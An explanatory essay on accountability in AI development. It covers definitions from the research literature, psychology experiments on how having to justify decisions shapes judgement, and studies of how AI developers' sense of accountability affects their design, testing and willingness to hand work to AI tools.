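# Accountability and the trade-off between innovation and safety in AI development

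## What does accountability mean in AI development, and what is being traded off?

Accountability in AI development means making the people who build AI systems answer for their decisions. An engineer may have to explain a design choice to a manager, an executive may have to defend a launch to the board, and a company may have to justify its testing to a regulator or a court. Accountability matters for safety because developers repeatedly choose between releasing a system sooner and spending longer on tests and safeguards, and they usually have some idea who will ask them about that choice later.

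Small firms that sell hiring software face that choice, and so do the handful of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Researchers who study individual developers have mostly recruited ordinary software engineers or laboratory volunteers. What we know about the frontier companies comes largely from recent cases, so a finding about one group may not hold for the other.

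### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

In everyday speech, "accountable" is often just a compliment. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government, Mark Bovens compared the loose concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower one, which many writers on AI have since borrowed. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a person or a body. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

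Suppose a product lead ships a chatbot update before the testers have finished. The lead is the actor. A safety committee inside the company is a forum if the lead has to explain the decision to it, its members can question the explanation and judge it inadequate, and the lead can face consequences, such as a blocked release or a lost bonus.

Transparency and control can each exist without accountability. A company that posts its test results on a website is being transparent, but Bovens counts this as accountability only if a particular forum scrutinises the results. Control is a broader idea than accountability. A government that capped a company's computing power would slow it down without anyone having to justify anything.

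Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not be legal, and can include having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum also need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only expose a failure may still prompt a parliament to act on it.

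The definition leaves implicit the standards by which conduct is judged. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) lists standards as a separate feature. That seems right for AI, because if nobody has settled how much testing is enough, a committee and a product lead can argue indefinitely over whether two weeks was negligent. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), goes further and treats accountability as absent unless actor, forum, standards, process and implications are all in place. Many working arrangements would fail that test.

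Accountability can affect a release even though developers give their account afterward. Bovens points out that actors anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust beforehand. Most of the hope people place in accountability as a safety measure depends on this anticipation.

### Responsibility and liability

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to distinguish several meanings of "responsible". An actor is causally responsible if it was one of the causes, and this crash had many, including the inattentive safety driver and well-documented engineering failures. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties attached to a job, which for the driver meant watching the road and taking over when needed. To be morally responsible, a person must have caused the harm, been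 able to act otherwise, and been in a position to foresee what might happen.

Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a legal duty to pay. To succeed in a negligence claim, the most common route to liability in English-speaking legal systems, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. In the Uber case, only the safety driver carried criminal liability; prosecutors did not charge the company's self-driving unit. Porter and colleagues see this as an unfair case of the person nearest the accident taking the legal blame for decisions that others made long before.

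Accountability in Bovens's sense can exist where neither of the others does. A board may summon an executive to explain a release that hurt nobody. Porter and colleagues define liability as beginning only once harm has occurred, though they leave out public law, under which a regulator may be able to fine a company simply for skipping a required step. People can also be accountable for harm they did not cause. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) note that institutions may single out people because they are wealthy, can supply an explanation, or hold a senior post. Conversely, an engineer whose careless work caused a failure may leave the company and never have to answer to any forum.

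The term "accountability" is used in different ways. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a survey of the field, treats liability as a sub-concept of accountability, while Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame. Distinguishing these terms matters in practice because a reform that increases what companies must pay after an accident may not make anyone explain their decisions before an accident happens.

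### The duty on paper and the duty people feel

Two engineers working under the same rules can behave differently if only one expects to be questioned about the work. Organisational psychologists call this expectation felt or perceived accountability. *An accountability account*, a research review by Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), describes it as a state of mind. Someone who feels accountable believes that an audience that matters may evaluate their work, that they may have to explain it, and that rewards or penalties depend on the result, even if no evaluation ever takes place. The review also reports a common distinction between accountability, which requires another person, and a sense of responsibility, which someone can feel with no audience but their own conscience.

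A sign-off form that nobody reads therefore creates a formal duty but very little perceived accountability, while a colleague who always asks about the failed tests may create a good deal of it without formal authority. *A validated measurement for felt relational accountability in the public sector* (Overman, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2021) argues that formal mechanisms work largely through individual perception, and measures whether public officials see the body they answer to as legitimate and as expert enough to judge them. The expertise condition could be hard to meet in AI development, where an engineer may doubt that a board member or a judge understands the system.

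Bartsch's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2026) defines software developers' perceived accountability as their awareness that they must explain and justify their decisions about an algorithmic system to a forum, and reports that it can lead to both more cautious design and less innovation. Developers do not all mean the same thing by accountability. When Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues interviewed 17 AI developers, those who judged actions by their consequences tended to describe it as a form of quality assurance, while those who thought in terms of duties described it as a virtue that they and their systems had to live up to. This matches the distinction in Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* between accountability as a good quality in a person or organisation and accountability as a mechanism, and a manager who promises one may deliver the other.

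### Judging the process or the outcome

The forum can judge how the actor made a decision, including which tests the team ran, whom it consulted and what it did about bad results (process accountability), or it can judge how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that most real systems mix the two, with the emphasis depending on the task. Interviews by Schmidt, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Elevating Developers’ Accountability Awareness in AI Systems Development*, suggest that the distinction also holds for people who build AI.

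Defenders of process accountability think it unfair and wasteful to punish people for bad luck, since employees control their procedures but not everything that happens afterwards. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that procedures become rituals, with staff pointing to a completed checklist when things go wrong, and that pressure for results makes people find better methods than the official ones. Patil and colleagues see a trade-off in which judging process gives managers more control over decisions, while judging outcomes encourages innovation. Laboratory experiments have tended to favour process, though Patil and colleagues doubt that the experiments resemble actual workplaces closely enough to settle the matter.

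### What speed and safety compete for

Safety work takes time, and a developer earns nothing from a model held back for testing. It also takes staff, because engineers who are trying to trick a model into giving dangerous advice are not working on the next product. Large evaluations compete for computing power because they run on the same kinds of chips as training and customer service. Some safeguards also limit what a product can do. A filter strict enough to stop most harmful requests will refuse some harmless ones, and an assistant that cannot send email or spend money is safer but less useful than one that can.

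Innovation and safety can conflict within a single job. Porter and colleagues argue that an employer should not give an engineer a delivery deadline that conflicts with the engineer's duty to make the product acceptably safe. In practice, many people are responsible for both meeting deadlines and ensuring safety.

Speed and safety do not always compete. After the Arizona death, Uber stopped its road tests and did not run cars in self-driving mode on public roads again until that December. A fault that testers catch in the first week may take a day to repair. If the fault emerges after launch, the company may have to withdraw the product, investigate, retrain the model and win back customers. A company has selfish reasons to do any safety work that saves more time than it uses. Accountability makes a difference to the remaining safety work that would be worth doing for everyone affected but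 would not be profitable for the company.

### A release decision in numbers

The following illustration uses invented figures. A company has a model ready for release. Further testing would delay it at a cost C of $4 million. Without the tests there is a probability p of 2% that the model causes a harm H of $1 billion; with them the probability falls to q, which is 1%. The tests therefore remove an expected harm of

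(p − q) × H = 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million.

Society as a whole gains from the delay, by $6 million if nobody outside the company loses anything by waiting. (If users would lose more than $6 million by going without the model, early release would be the better choice for society as well.)

The company does its own sum. It expects to bear only a share a of any harm, through damages, fines and lost custom, while strangers bear the rest. So it delays only if

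a × (p − q) × H > C,

which with these figures means that a must exceed 0.4. A company that expects to bear a tenth of the harm sees a benefit of $1 million from testing, compares it with a cost of $4 million, and releases. Its managers need not be reckless or ignorant of the risk. They may agree with every number that a worried outsider would use, apart from the share that falls on them, and that share can stay small for reasons as simple as a company's inability to pay for a very large disaster.

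Raising a is not the only way to change the decision. Suppose a stays at 0.1 and a regulator inspects half of all releases and fines companies that skipped the tests. Testing becomes the less expensive choice if the expected fine exceeds $3 million, so the fine would have to exceed $6 million. This is process accountability, and it applies whether or not the model hurts anyone. Or suppose a disaster would also force the company to withdraw the product. If withdrawal would cost the company more than an additional $300 million, testing pays even at a = 0.1, because the failure would cause a much more costly delay than the tests.

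Managers' beliefs about risk affect their decision as much as the share of the harm they expect to pay for. If they think the tests would lower the risk only from 2% to 1.7%, they put the expected benefit at $3 million and release the model without them, even when they expect to pay for all of the harm. Greater liability cannot directly correct a mistaken estimate, but a forum that asks managers how they arrived at 1.7% might.

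A forum learns little from outcomes when disasters are rare. On the same figures, about 98 of 100 untested releases like this one would cause no harm, compared with about 99 of 100 tested releases. A board that looks only at results would see almost identical records and might well promote the manager who shipped earlier.

### When accountability favours speed

Bovens's definition does not require the account to be about safety. Grote, Parker and Crowston note in *Taming Artificial Intelligence* that the forum may be an employer, a group of peers, a regulator, a court or society at large, and that organisations use accountability to align people's behaviour with organisational goals. In the standard economic theory of the firm, managers answer to shareholders so that they serve the shareholders' interests rather than their own. If shareholders mainly want growth, making managers more accountable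 to them increases the pressure to release AI systems.

In the illustration, a team that answers mainly to investors or product managers has to explain the $4 million cost of delay. That cost is certain, it appears in this quarter's figures, and everyone knows whose decision caused it. The $10 million in avoided harm is an average over disasters that will probably not happen, and most of the victims would be people the team never meets. If the team feels the full cost of delay but only a fifth of the harm, it weighs $4 million against $2 million and ships without testing. If its managers then stop penalising it for most of the delay, so that it feels only $1.6 million of the cost, the team tests, even though nobody has made it more accountable for harm.

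Most teams answer to several forums, each of which wants different information and applies its own criteria. Conduct that satisfies one forum may therefore fail with another, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An investor may consider a six-week delay poor execution, while a regulator would consider it ordinary care. Predicting whether accountability will make a particular release safer requires knowing who must answer to whom, and for what.

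## How does having to justify a decision change the decision?

People who expect to justify a decision start preparing to do so before they decide, which can change what they choose. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed a model of this process that Hall and colleagues describe as by far the most influential in accountability research. Tetlock assumed that people want the approval of those they answer to and would rather not think harder than necessary. In his model, their response depends mainly on whether they know their audience's views and whether they have already taken a position.

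### Conforming, self-criticism and self-defence

Someone who knows what the audience thinks and has not yet committed to a position can adopt the same view. This takes little effort, partly because a listener who already agrees is unlikely to demand a rigorous defence, as Sluga points out in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability experiments.

Someone who does not know the audience's views cannot take that shortcut. Their best preparation is to imagine objections from several directions, which may reveal weaknesses in their own reasoning in time to act on them. Tetlock called this pre-emptive self-criticism.

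Once people have committed to a decision, changing their minds in front of an audience can look weak, so they put most of their effort into finding reasons they were right. Tetlock called this defensive bolstering.

The model explained findings that had seemed contradictory. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes several. Negotiators who must justify a deal to the people they represent find it harder to compromise, apparently because their constituents like toughness. In other experiments, accountable people became less overconfident when predicting how others would behave. In a business simulation by Fox and Staw, decision makers were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Tetlock attributes these different responses to what people knew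 about their audience and what they had already done.

### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock and colleagues tested the whole model at once. They asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, capital punishment, a nuclear weapons freeze and tuition at the University of California. Some participants answered anonymously. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded discussion. Some of them were told that this person was consistently liberal, some that the person was consistently conservative, and some nothing about the person's politics.

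The researchers also varied whether participants wrote down their thoughts before or after marking their position on a scale. They randomly assigned participants to the resulting eight groups.

Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave a 1 to people who saw only one side of an issue, for example those who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric. They gave a 3 to people who recognised competing considerations, such as the horror of some crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person, and a 5 to people who also explained how those considerations relate to each other.

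| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

*Mean scores in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues. Both scales run from 1 to 7; a higher attitude score is more liberal.*

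People's thoughts were most complex when they faced an audience whose politics they didn't know and had not yet taken a position. The gain was modest, since their average complexity score of 2.05 is about halfway between seeing one side of an issue and seeing two. People who knew the audience's politics shifted their stated opinions towards it, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions.

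Taking a position anonymously did not make people think more simply (1.64 against 1.56). Their thoughts became simpler only when they had taken a position and also expected to defend it. Expecting an audience seems to have made them more rigid, more than having made up their minds did.

People who marked their position straight away barely shifted towards the audience. Tetlock had expected them to shift even without time to think, because he thought conformity was almost automatic. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the people who did shift had worked to see the issue as their discussion partner would, and had partly come round to that view. If so, people who conform may be quite sincere.

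The experiment is a limited guide to working life. The audience was a fellow participant with no power over anyone's salary, so conforming was probably less tempting than it would be in front of a boss. The questions also had no correct answers, so the results don't show whether more complex thinking led to better decisions.

### When accountability improves judgement

Other experiments did have a standard of accuracy, and by the end of the 1990s there were enough of them to compare. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking under rather demanding conditions. People must learn before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and they must not know what the audience thinks. They should also believe that the audience wants an accurate answer, is reasonably well informed,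 has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they reach their judgement than about what it is.

Most of these conditions follow from the model. A poor argument can satisfy an ill-informed audience, and an audience that wants a particular answer encourages people to give it. On timing, Sluga describes an experiment in which Tetlock tested whether accountability reduces people's usual tendency to give too much weight to the evidence they read first. It did so only among people who knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement. Those who found out afterwards had already formed an impression.

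Ordinary workplaces routinely fail to meet the conditions. Employees usually know what their manager wants. They are often asked to explain a decision after something has gone wrong, when they have reason to defend it. The people they answer to may also want something other than accuracy. Sluga gives the example of managers, who tend to give higher performance ratings when they must justify them to the employees being rated. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of staff at several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

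Tetlock told the journalist Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions, but that most forms of it do not improve them and only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical. Anyone who proposes "more accountability" as a remedy for careless AI releases therefore still has to work out which form would have that effect.

Even the right kind of accountability can produce effort that does not help. People who must explain their reasoning tend to use more of the available information, but Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) argue that this may help only in tasks where a good judgement requires weighing all of it.

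### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Researchers had compared process accountability with outcome accountability before Lerner and Tetlock's review, and they have run many more experiments since. Typically, experimenters tell some participants that they will have to explain how they reached a decision, and others that only the result will count. Sluga reviewed these comparisons and found that most favour process accountability.

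In a well-known 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, participants who expected to explain their decision process put less additional money into a failing course of action than those who expected to answer for the outcome. For years researchers cited this as a reason to judge people on their decision process. However, FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public catalogue of replication studies, lists only one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They followed the original procedure closely and found no effect, then tried again with more participants and a stronger manipulation and still found none.

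An experiment by Pitesa and Thau is closer to the release problem, because the person deciding could profit from a risk that fell on someone else. Participants made simulated investments and could choose options likely to earn them money while losing money for the person they represented. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* recounts that participants who expected to explain the outcome made more of these selfish choices, while those who expected to explain their decision process made fewer. Having to explain the process apparently made people feel less powerful and so less free to act in their own interest.

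The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made predictions from several clues. Process accountability improved judgement when people could work out what each clue was worth separately and add up the values. It gave no such advantage when a clue's meaning depended on the others, as when two medicines are safe separately but dangerous together.

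There are reasonable arguments for judging people by results. Sluga points out that organisations ultimately care about results, and that people focus on whatever their evaluators look at. A safety team praised for thorough documentation may therefore focus on documentation rather than safety. Experiments also show that when the prescribed method is wrong for the task, people accountable only for results do better than people accountable for their process. Results can also be easier to check, though an organisation that chooses a bad measure of them will still get bad results.

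Outcome accountability draws other objections besides the unfairness of punishing bad luck. *Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity*, a field study of nurses, cites arguments that judging people on results beyond their control causes stress, poor communication and worse performance. It can also tempt people to hide errors. Another objection is that it gives no guidance, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. There is little evidence for the stress explanation, though. Sluga knew of only one experiment in this literature that measured stress, and participants reported similar levels under both kinds of accountability.

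### A ten-month test with forecasters

Almost all of these experiments lasted a single session, which left participants little time to learn from their results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer one inside a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test or further Russian annexations in Ukraine. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise their forecasts as news came in.

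All of these forecasters took the same 90-minute course in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three systems. Under outcome accountability, their scores depended only on accuracy. Under process accountability, half of a person's score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and following news links. The other half came from other trained forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. The hybrid system weighted accuracy and process equally.

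Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (confidently wrong every time). For a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who gives probability f to the answer that turns out to be right scores

2 × (1 − f)².

Someone who put 75% on the right answer would score 0.125, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.5.

When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome accountability group scored best at 0.277, followed by the hybrid group at 0.297 and the process accountability group at 0.330. On a two-option question, a forecaster would score 0.277 by giving the right answer a probability of about 63%, and 0.330 by giving it about 59%. The gap between the outcome and process groups widened over the season. Among individual forecasters, the gap was smaller, and the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome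 group.

The process group was best at sharing what it knew. When other forecasters read its written explanations, they revised their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. Across all the groups, 85% of these revisions improved accuracy. An organisation that needs its staff to learn from one another might reasonably accept slightly worse individual forecasts, or use the hybrid system and lose very little accuracy or knowledge sharing.

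Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability at all, and found a much larger difference (0.28 against 0.41). This comparison is less reliable because the groups were not well matched and the unaccountable forecasters received no feedback on how their forecasts turned out, so feedback may explain some of the benefit. The process group's disappointing result might also reflect the particular scoring system, which the researchers had only one chance to design. Forecasters who reported following the recommended practices were more accurate in every group, yet the group with the strongest incentive to follow them was the least accurate.

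The tournament suited outcome accountability unusually well because forecasters answering for accuracy received about three scores a month, and each question had a clear answer within the season. AI disasters are too rare to provide feedback at that rate, and in the earlier example 98 of 100 untested releases turned out fine. Outcome accountability is better suited to frequent events. For example, a company could ask its release team to predict how many serious faults users will report in the first month, and then judge the team on the accuracy of its predictions. However, a good record on common faults would not prove that the team could judge rare ones.

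### How firm the evidence is

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, a 2022 meta-analysis of nine experiments, including the forecasting tournament, found no significant overall difference between the two systems. But performance was better under outcome accountability in the six experiments with complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and better under process accountability in the three with simple tasks, by almost a full standard deviation.

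This resolution partly agrees with what de Langhe and colleagues found, but the evidence for it is weak. Results varied enormously even among tasks of supposedly similar difficulty. The coders gave inventing ideas for a new product the lowest possible complexity score, a score few product developers would accept. The data also show signs of errors. The group sizes listed for the nine experiments add up to 1,362 people, although the stated total is 1,080, and two unrelated studies have the same pair of group sizes.

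Independent replications are rare. Sluga found almost none in the research on process and outcome accountability. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for a 1976 experiment by Staw on personal responsibility, which preceded the related work on failing investments. In some areas, field experiments are even rarer. According to *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), no earlier field experiment in a workplace had tested whether accountability reduces discrimination, though managers are often told that it will.

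Several kinds of experiment support the claim that accountability can improve or damage judgement, depending on the audience and the timing. There is much weaker evidence that process accountability is generally better than outcome accountability, or the reverse.

### One release meeting, three versions

None of these experiments studied AI companies, so applying them to a release decision is an inference. In the earlier example, a company could release its model now or spend $4 million on a delay for more tests. A product lead must recommend one of these options at a meeting. The recommendation depends largely on whether the lead expects the tests to cut the risk of a disaster from 2% to 1%, which would justify the delay, or only to 1.7%, which would not.

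Suppose first that everyone knows the chief executive wants to ship this month. Tetlock's model predicts that a lead who is still undecided will move towards recommending release. The risk estimate is especially likely to shift, because nobody can check whether 1% or 1.7% is right. The lead may look at the problem from the chief executive's side and come to find the case for shipping more persuasive, much as the participants did when they wrote down their thoughts before a discussion with a partner whose views they knew. The chief executive then hears a sincere recommendation that contains little independent information. A chief executive known to favour delay would get a more cautious release, but not better reasoning about it.

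Now suppose the lead must answer to reviewers from elsewhere in the company, and has known this since the project began. The lead does not know which way the reviewers lean but expects them to understand the tests. These conditions are close to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend. They give the lead a reason to ask where the 1.7% came from before a reviewer does, and to look again at the test result that is hardest to explain. The lead may still recommend shipping, since self-criticism makes people consider more objections but does not determine which ones should decide the matter.

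An arrangement like this would be hard to keep up. After a few meetings, staff will know that one reviewer always asks about cyberattacks and another worries about missing the quarter's targets, and they can prepare for each. Changing the reviewers from time to time might help, but not much if the lead could still guess what the chief executive wanted and cared more about that.

In the last version, the company has already announced that the model will launch on Thursday. A team that has publicly committed to a launch has good reason to prepare a list of passed tests and an explanation for each failed one. Tougher questioning may only lead the team to defend the launch better, particularly if people fear for their jobs, as the decision makers in Fox and Staw's simulation did.

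This prediction is uncertain because participants in the 1989 experiment defended positions they had chosen themselves, whereas the marketing department may have imposed the launch date on a product lead, who might be grateful for an excuse to move it. A replication of Simonson and Staw also failed, so a change in accountability may not reliably affect people's attachment to a failing plan. Still, a company that wants its reviewers' questions to influence the decision would do well to hold the meeting before it announces the date.

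## What do AI developers do differently when they feel accountable?

Unlike the psychologists above, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany have studied AI developers, using an experiment, surveys and interviews. Most of their work concerns perceived accountability, and they did not study the release of frontier models.

### Making developers feel accountable

In *The Role of Process and Outcome Accountability Claims*, Schmidt, Bartsch and Adam (2023) tested putting a message inside the program where developers write their code. This is more direct than publishing AI principles or commissioning audits, as companies that want careful developers often do. Critics complain that principles and audits have little influence on the people writing the code.

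They designed four versions of the program's interface. Two told developers that they were accountable for the process of building a system, and the other two for its outcomes. One version in each pair also included tools for monitoring and evaluating the system, as evidence for the claim.

In an online experiment with 164 AI developers, the process message alone raised perceived accountability more than the outcome message alone. When combined with the monitoring tools, the two messages worked about equally well.

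The researchers based the designs partly on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think concretely about things close to them and abstractly about things further away. A developer's procedures, such as the tests to run this afternoon, are close. The harm that a finished system might do to a stranger next year is distant, but a tool that displays the system's behaviour may make that harm feel closer. Schmidt (2025), in a dissertation subtitled *An Analysis of AI Developers' Perceptions and Behavioral Responses*, similarly concludes that developers perceive process accountability more readily and need extra help to perceive outcome accountability as strongly.

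The Darmstadt experiment found an advantage for process accountability only in how accountable developers felt, whereas the laboratory research on judgement tested whether people decided better. Someone can feel accountable and still choose badly. The message also did not create a forum where developers would have to answer questions about the tests. If nobody ever questions them, developers may stop noticing the reminder, and an online experiment is a poor way to find out how soon.

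Schmidt and colleagues published the experiment in full in 2025, along with follow-up interviews. In the interviews, developers said that organisational and personal conditions affect how accountable they feel, so a message that works in one company may have little effect in another.

### What accountable developers say they would build

The closest evidence on design comes from *How AI Developers' Perceived Accountability Shapes Their AI Design Decisions* (Bartsch and Schmidt, 2023), a survey of 132 AI developers that used scenarios to study three properties of an AI system. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person, inscrutability is how hard it is to understand why the system does what it does, and learning is how far the system keeps changing after deployment.

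Developers who felt more accountable tended to favour systems that were less autonomous and less inscrutable, but more capable of learning after deployment. How much freedom developers felt they had at work partly explained these relationships. Making developers more accountable may therefore have a different effect if a company also changes how much they can decide for themselves.

The survey doesn't establish that accountability causes cautious design. Some people may be cautious by temperament, and so both feel more accountable and prefer systems they can control. The kind of system people build could also affect how accountable they feel. Miller, in *Simultaneous pursuit of accountability for regulatory compliance, financial benefits, and societal impacts* (2025), surveyed people in the United States who had worked on AI projects and found that what they were accountable for varied with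 the kind of system they were building, including whether it was autonomous.

Another weakness of scenarios is that respondents face no consequences for choosing a less autonomous system on a questionnaire. At work, the same choice might mean telling a customer that the product will not do what the sales team promised.

### Are those designs safer?

Even if accountability does cause all three preferences, they would not all make a system safer.

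Giving a system less autonomy usually gives a person the chance to stop it before it does damage. That helps only if the person is paying attention, and someone who approves two hundred recommendations a day may not read any of them closely. In some tasks, waiting for a person adds danger, as it would if an automatic emergency brake needed the driver's approval before it could engage.

A system that is easier to understand is easier to test and repair, and outsiders can challenge its decisions, but it may also be less accurate. A hospital could choose a simple model that its doctors can follow over a complex one that misses fewer tumours. Its patients would not obviously be safer, but the developers would find the simple model easier to defend in front of a committee. Developers who want to have a good explanation ready often choose the same design as they would to prevent harm, but in a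 case like this they may not.

Learning after deployment is the hardest of the three to call cautious, although Schmidt's dissertation counts it as a sign of cautious, risk-averse design. A system that keeps learning can correct mistakes that the testers missed, and a developer who expects complaints may value a product that can improve in response to them. But the system can also learn new mistakes from unrepresentative data or from users who deliberately give it bad examples. If a company tests a system in March and the system keeps learning, the test results may no longer describe it in June. The version that the company approved for wider use in its release review would then no longer exist. Anyone who later asked the developers to account for the system's behaviour would also struggle to separate what they had designed from what the system had learned after release.

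Miller notes that the European Union's AI Act defines AI systems partly by their autonomy and adaptiveness, and argues that adaptiveness after deployment can affect how the law classifies a system. The developers in the Darmstadt survey who felt most accountable wanted less autonomy and more adaptiveness. So a regulator who hoped stronger accountability would keep systems as they were when tested might be disappointed.

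### Better code, and fewer people willing to write it

Bartsch, Milani and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 developers about their AI projects and concluded that perceived accountability leads to more closely scrutinised systems. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism*, the interview study of 17 developers described earlier, found that those who saw accountability as quality assurance mostly spoke of its effects on operations, while those who saw it as a virtue more often spoke of ethical effects.

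The most detailed of these interview studies is about open-source software, which anyone may use and modify for free. Much of the AI industry depends on it. For *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability* (2024), Bartsch, Lother and colleagues interviewed 26 contributors to popular AI projects such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, two toolkits for building AI models. Five also maintained a project, and many of the rest wrote code only in their free time.

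Open source is a useful setting for studying this because formal accountability there is weak. Of the 70 most popular AI projects that the researchers examined, 56 used one of two standard licences that supply the code "as is" and exclude the developers' liability for faults. Volunteers also have no salary or bonus to lose. Yet many contributors felt accountable, especially if many other projects relied on their code, if an employer paid them to write it, or if future employers might look at it.

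Developers who felt accountable said they checked their code more carefully and were more willing to fix bugs that users reported. One contributor admitted releasing updates without considering whether they created a serious security risk, and thought a legal obligation would improve the code. Another said their team always tested changes to company tools before releasing them, because clients used those tools.

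Bartsch and colleagues call the improvement in quality "assumed". They did not inspect anyone's code, and the contributor who favoured legal obligations was predicting the effect of a rule that did not exist. The comparison between company work and spare-time work is also hard to interpret, because paid developers may simply have more time to test.

Good code can also make an unsafe product. The researchers defined high-quality code as secure, reliable and able to do its job, and a program for making deceptive fake videos could meet that definition. One contributor acknowledged that a project could be misused but said they would still contribute if they thought it did more good than bad. Accountability for whether code works may not settle whether anyone should release it.

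In the interviews, contributors who felt more accountable were also less inclined to take part. They had joined to solve their own problems or because they enjoyed programming, and having to justify the results felt like an unpaid job. One maintainer predicted that if contributors had to answer for everything they published, "nobody would make open source work". Another contributor suggested that users should choose between paying for code and accepting it without accountability.

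This effect may be smaller inside a company, because employees cannot leave as easily. Engineers there could instead avoid the riskiest projects or leave safety sign-off to someone else. The effect on safety also depends on which contributors leave. The code may improve if careless contributors leave, but if conscientious ones are the first to feel the burden, the project could lose the people it most needs.

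Bartsch and colleagues suggest that maintainers adjust accountability to the stage of the project. When maintainers want rapid progress, they could remind contributors that they do not have to justify their code, and when they want quality, require more testing and review by other developers. This might suit a project that nobody uses yet, but in a toolkit that thousands of products depend on, the fast stage could introduce faults that reach users before the careful stage begins. The researchers also warn that bugs get harder to fix as a project goes on.

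### Keeping the work away from AI

Accountability may also affect how much of their own work developers give to AI tools. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, sent 8,000 survey invitations to professional developers at Microsoft and received 1,193 responses. After removing incomplete, careless and uninformative answers, they analysed those of 448 people.

Participants rated each of their tasks on how accountable they felt for it, how much they identified with it, and how valuable and demanding it was. They also described in their own words what they did and did not want AI to do. Three language models sorted these descriptions into five levels of AI autonomy, from no involvement to full automation. Two researchers checked a sample and largely agreed with the models' classifications.

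Two of the steps between levels matter most. In the first, AI goes from making suggestions to producing work that a developer must approve. In the second, the work goes ahead without approval unless the developer steps in. The researchers estimated how the odds of accepting each step changed when a developer's rating of the task rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings typically varied.

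| Rating of the task | Letting AI produce the work | Making approval optional |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 0.82 (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identity | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |
| Demand | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | 1.20 (1.05–1.42) |
| Value | 0.95 (0.79–1.13) | 1.05 (0.87–1.27) |

*Odds ratios in the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio below 1 means that developers with a higher rating were less willing to take the step.*

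Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. The relationship is modest. An odds ratio of 0.82 would lower a 60% chance of accepting AI-produced work to about 55%. Participants' comments suggest a reason. One refused to let AI handle any work they were accountable for but welcomed its feedback, and another said of code review that approving something "puts my name on it".

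Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability governs the first step and professional identity governs the second, but the figures support this only loosely. The estimates for accountability at the two steps, 0.82 and 0.91, are close and their intervals overlap a great deal, so accountability may matter about equally at both. When the researchers analysed all five levels together, they found no significant relationship between accountability and how much autonomy developers accepted.

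Developers who found a task more demanding were more willing to make their own approval optional, which is a more worrying result for safety. One said they loved coding but had too much work to keep doing it themselves. If this also holds under deadlines, the developers with the least time to check AI's work would be the most likely to give up the required check, and a sense of accountability might not stop them.

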